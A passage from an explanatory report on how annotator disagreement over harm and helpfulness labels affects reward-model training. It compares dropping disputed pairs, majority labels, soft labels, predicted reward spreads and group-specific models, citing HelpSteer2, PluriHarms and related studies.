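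A second opinion helped much less with confident mistakes. Ten answers that people labelled harmful had been confidently passed as safe, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them, the same one. Some of the ten may be disputes rather than clear errors, because the two annotators disagreed on 29 answers, about 15% of those they both judged, and the final label in those cases followed one designated person. Either way, a system that asks for a second opinion only when it is uncertain would never send these ten answers for review.

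### Choosing how to train on disputed pairs

A developer who has several labels per pair can use them in five main ways. The right choice depends on why the annotators disagreed.

| Choice | What it assumes | Disagreement it suits | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop disputed pairs | Disputed labels are mostly useless | Careless labels, missing context | Practice on hard cases |
| Take the majority | The majority is right | Independent slips | The size of the minority |
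| Use soft labels | The average view is the right target | Slips, or a split that the developer wants to average | The difference between indifference and conflict |
| Predict a spread of rewards | A model can learn from text where people differ | Differences in values or taste | Simplicity, since someone must decide how to use the spread |
| Model groups separately | People within a group mostly agree | Stable differences between known groups | Data for each group, and minorities within it |

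NVIDIA took the first approach with HelpSteer2, whose labels concern helpfulness. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues report that kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, added reviews and kept only the three closest of up to five ratings. Removing the 10% of items with the widest remaining disagreement raised it to 0.791. In all, they and their contractor discarded about half of the ratings.

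A large reward model trained on HelpSteer2, which keeps only the closest ratings, chose the right answer in 92.8% of safety tests, compared with 81.2% for the same base model trained on HH-RLHF. The filter may explain little of this difference, because HelpSteer2 also has newer and better answers. The kappa calculated after filtering doesn't show how far people agree, because removing the outlying ratings automatically raises it, as the filters in ETHICS did.

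Dropping disputed pairs also assumes that the disagreement comes from the pair itself and not from how people were asked to judge it. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had students label 720 pairs from HH-RLHF for overall quality, half of them from the harm comparisons. Two students judged each pair, once by rating each answer and once by comparing the two. In the comparison format, removing the most disputed 13% of pairs raised kappa from 0.43 to 0.72. But the most disputed items in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a complete match and chance alone would give about 0.11. A filter based on two labels would therefore remove many pairs that people might have agreed on if asked differently, and keep others that they might have disputed.

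Training on majority labels does little harm when the goal is to predict which answer most people prefer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it gave slightly higher accuracy than training on every label, 66.3% against 64.8% on MultiPref. But it can make the reward model overconfident about disputed pairs. If annotators split three to one, the loss for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the shares is lowest at a reward difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. With a majority label, the same pair counts as unanimous, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and only the influence of other pairs limits the difference.

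Soft labels avoid this and also gave the better result for toxic comments. They still produce a single average view, and they need several labels per pair. They may also work poorly on new pairs, because the model has to predict the split from the text. Zhang and colleagues trained models on every label, so the training data included the splits, but the models still couldn't detect disputes.

Predicting a spread is most useful when a developer has a plan for the disputed cases. For the video game about overthrowing the government, the developer could respond to a wide spread by consulting a written rule instead of the reward. Another option is to subtract some of the spread from the reward, so that an answer a minority finds very harmful scores lower. That could make a chatbot more cautious, but not reliably, because people disagree about refusals too.

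The case for modelling groups separately depends on how much they differ. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's. The difference was 0.035, about a seventh of the reduction achieved by training on all the ratings. Agreement within the groups was low, with alphas for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model of "women's views" or "conservatives' views" would average over a lot of disagreement.

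Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the PluriHarms data. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to combine, while features of the prompts explained 27%. The researchers note that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Still, someone's age or politics is a weak predictor of how they will rate a particular request.

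Li and colleagues had more success fitting safety models to individual annotators, which significantly improved the predictions. This avoids assuming that members of a group think alike, but it needs many ratings from each person. Each of their annotators had rated 150 prompts, which a chatbot's users haven't done. The developer would have to ask users for ratings or guess their views from their conversations, and would still have to decide which requests to refuse regardless of the user's views.
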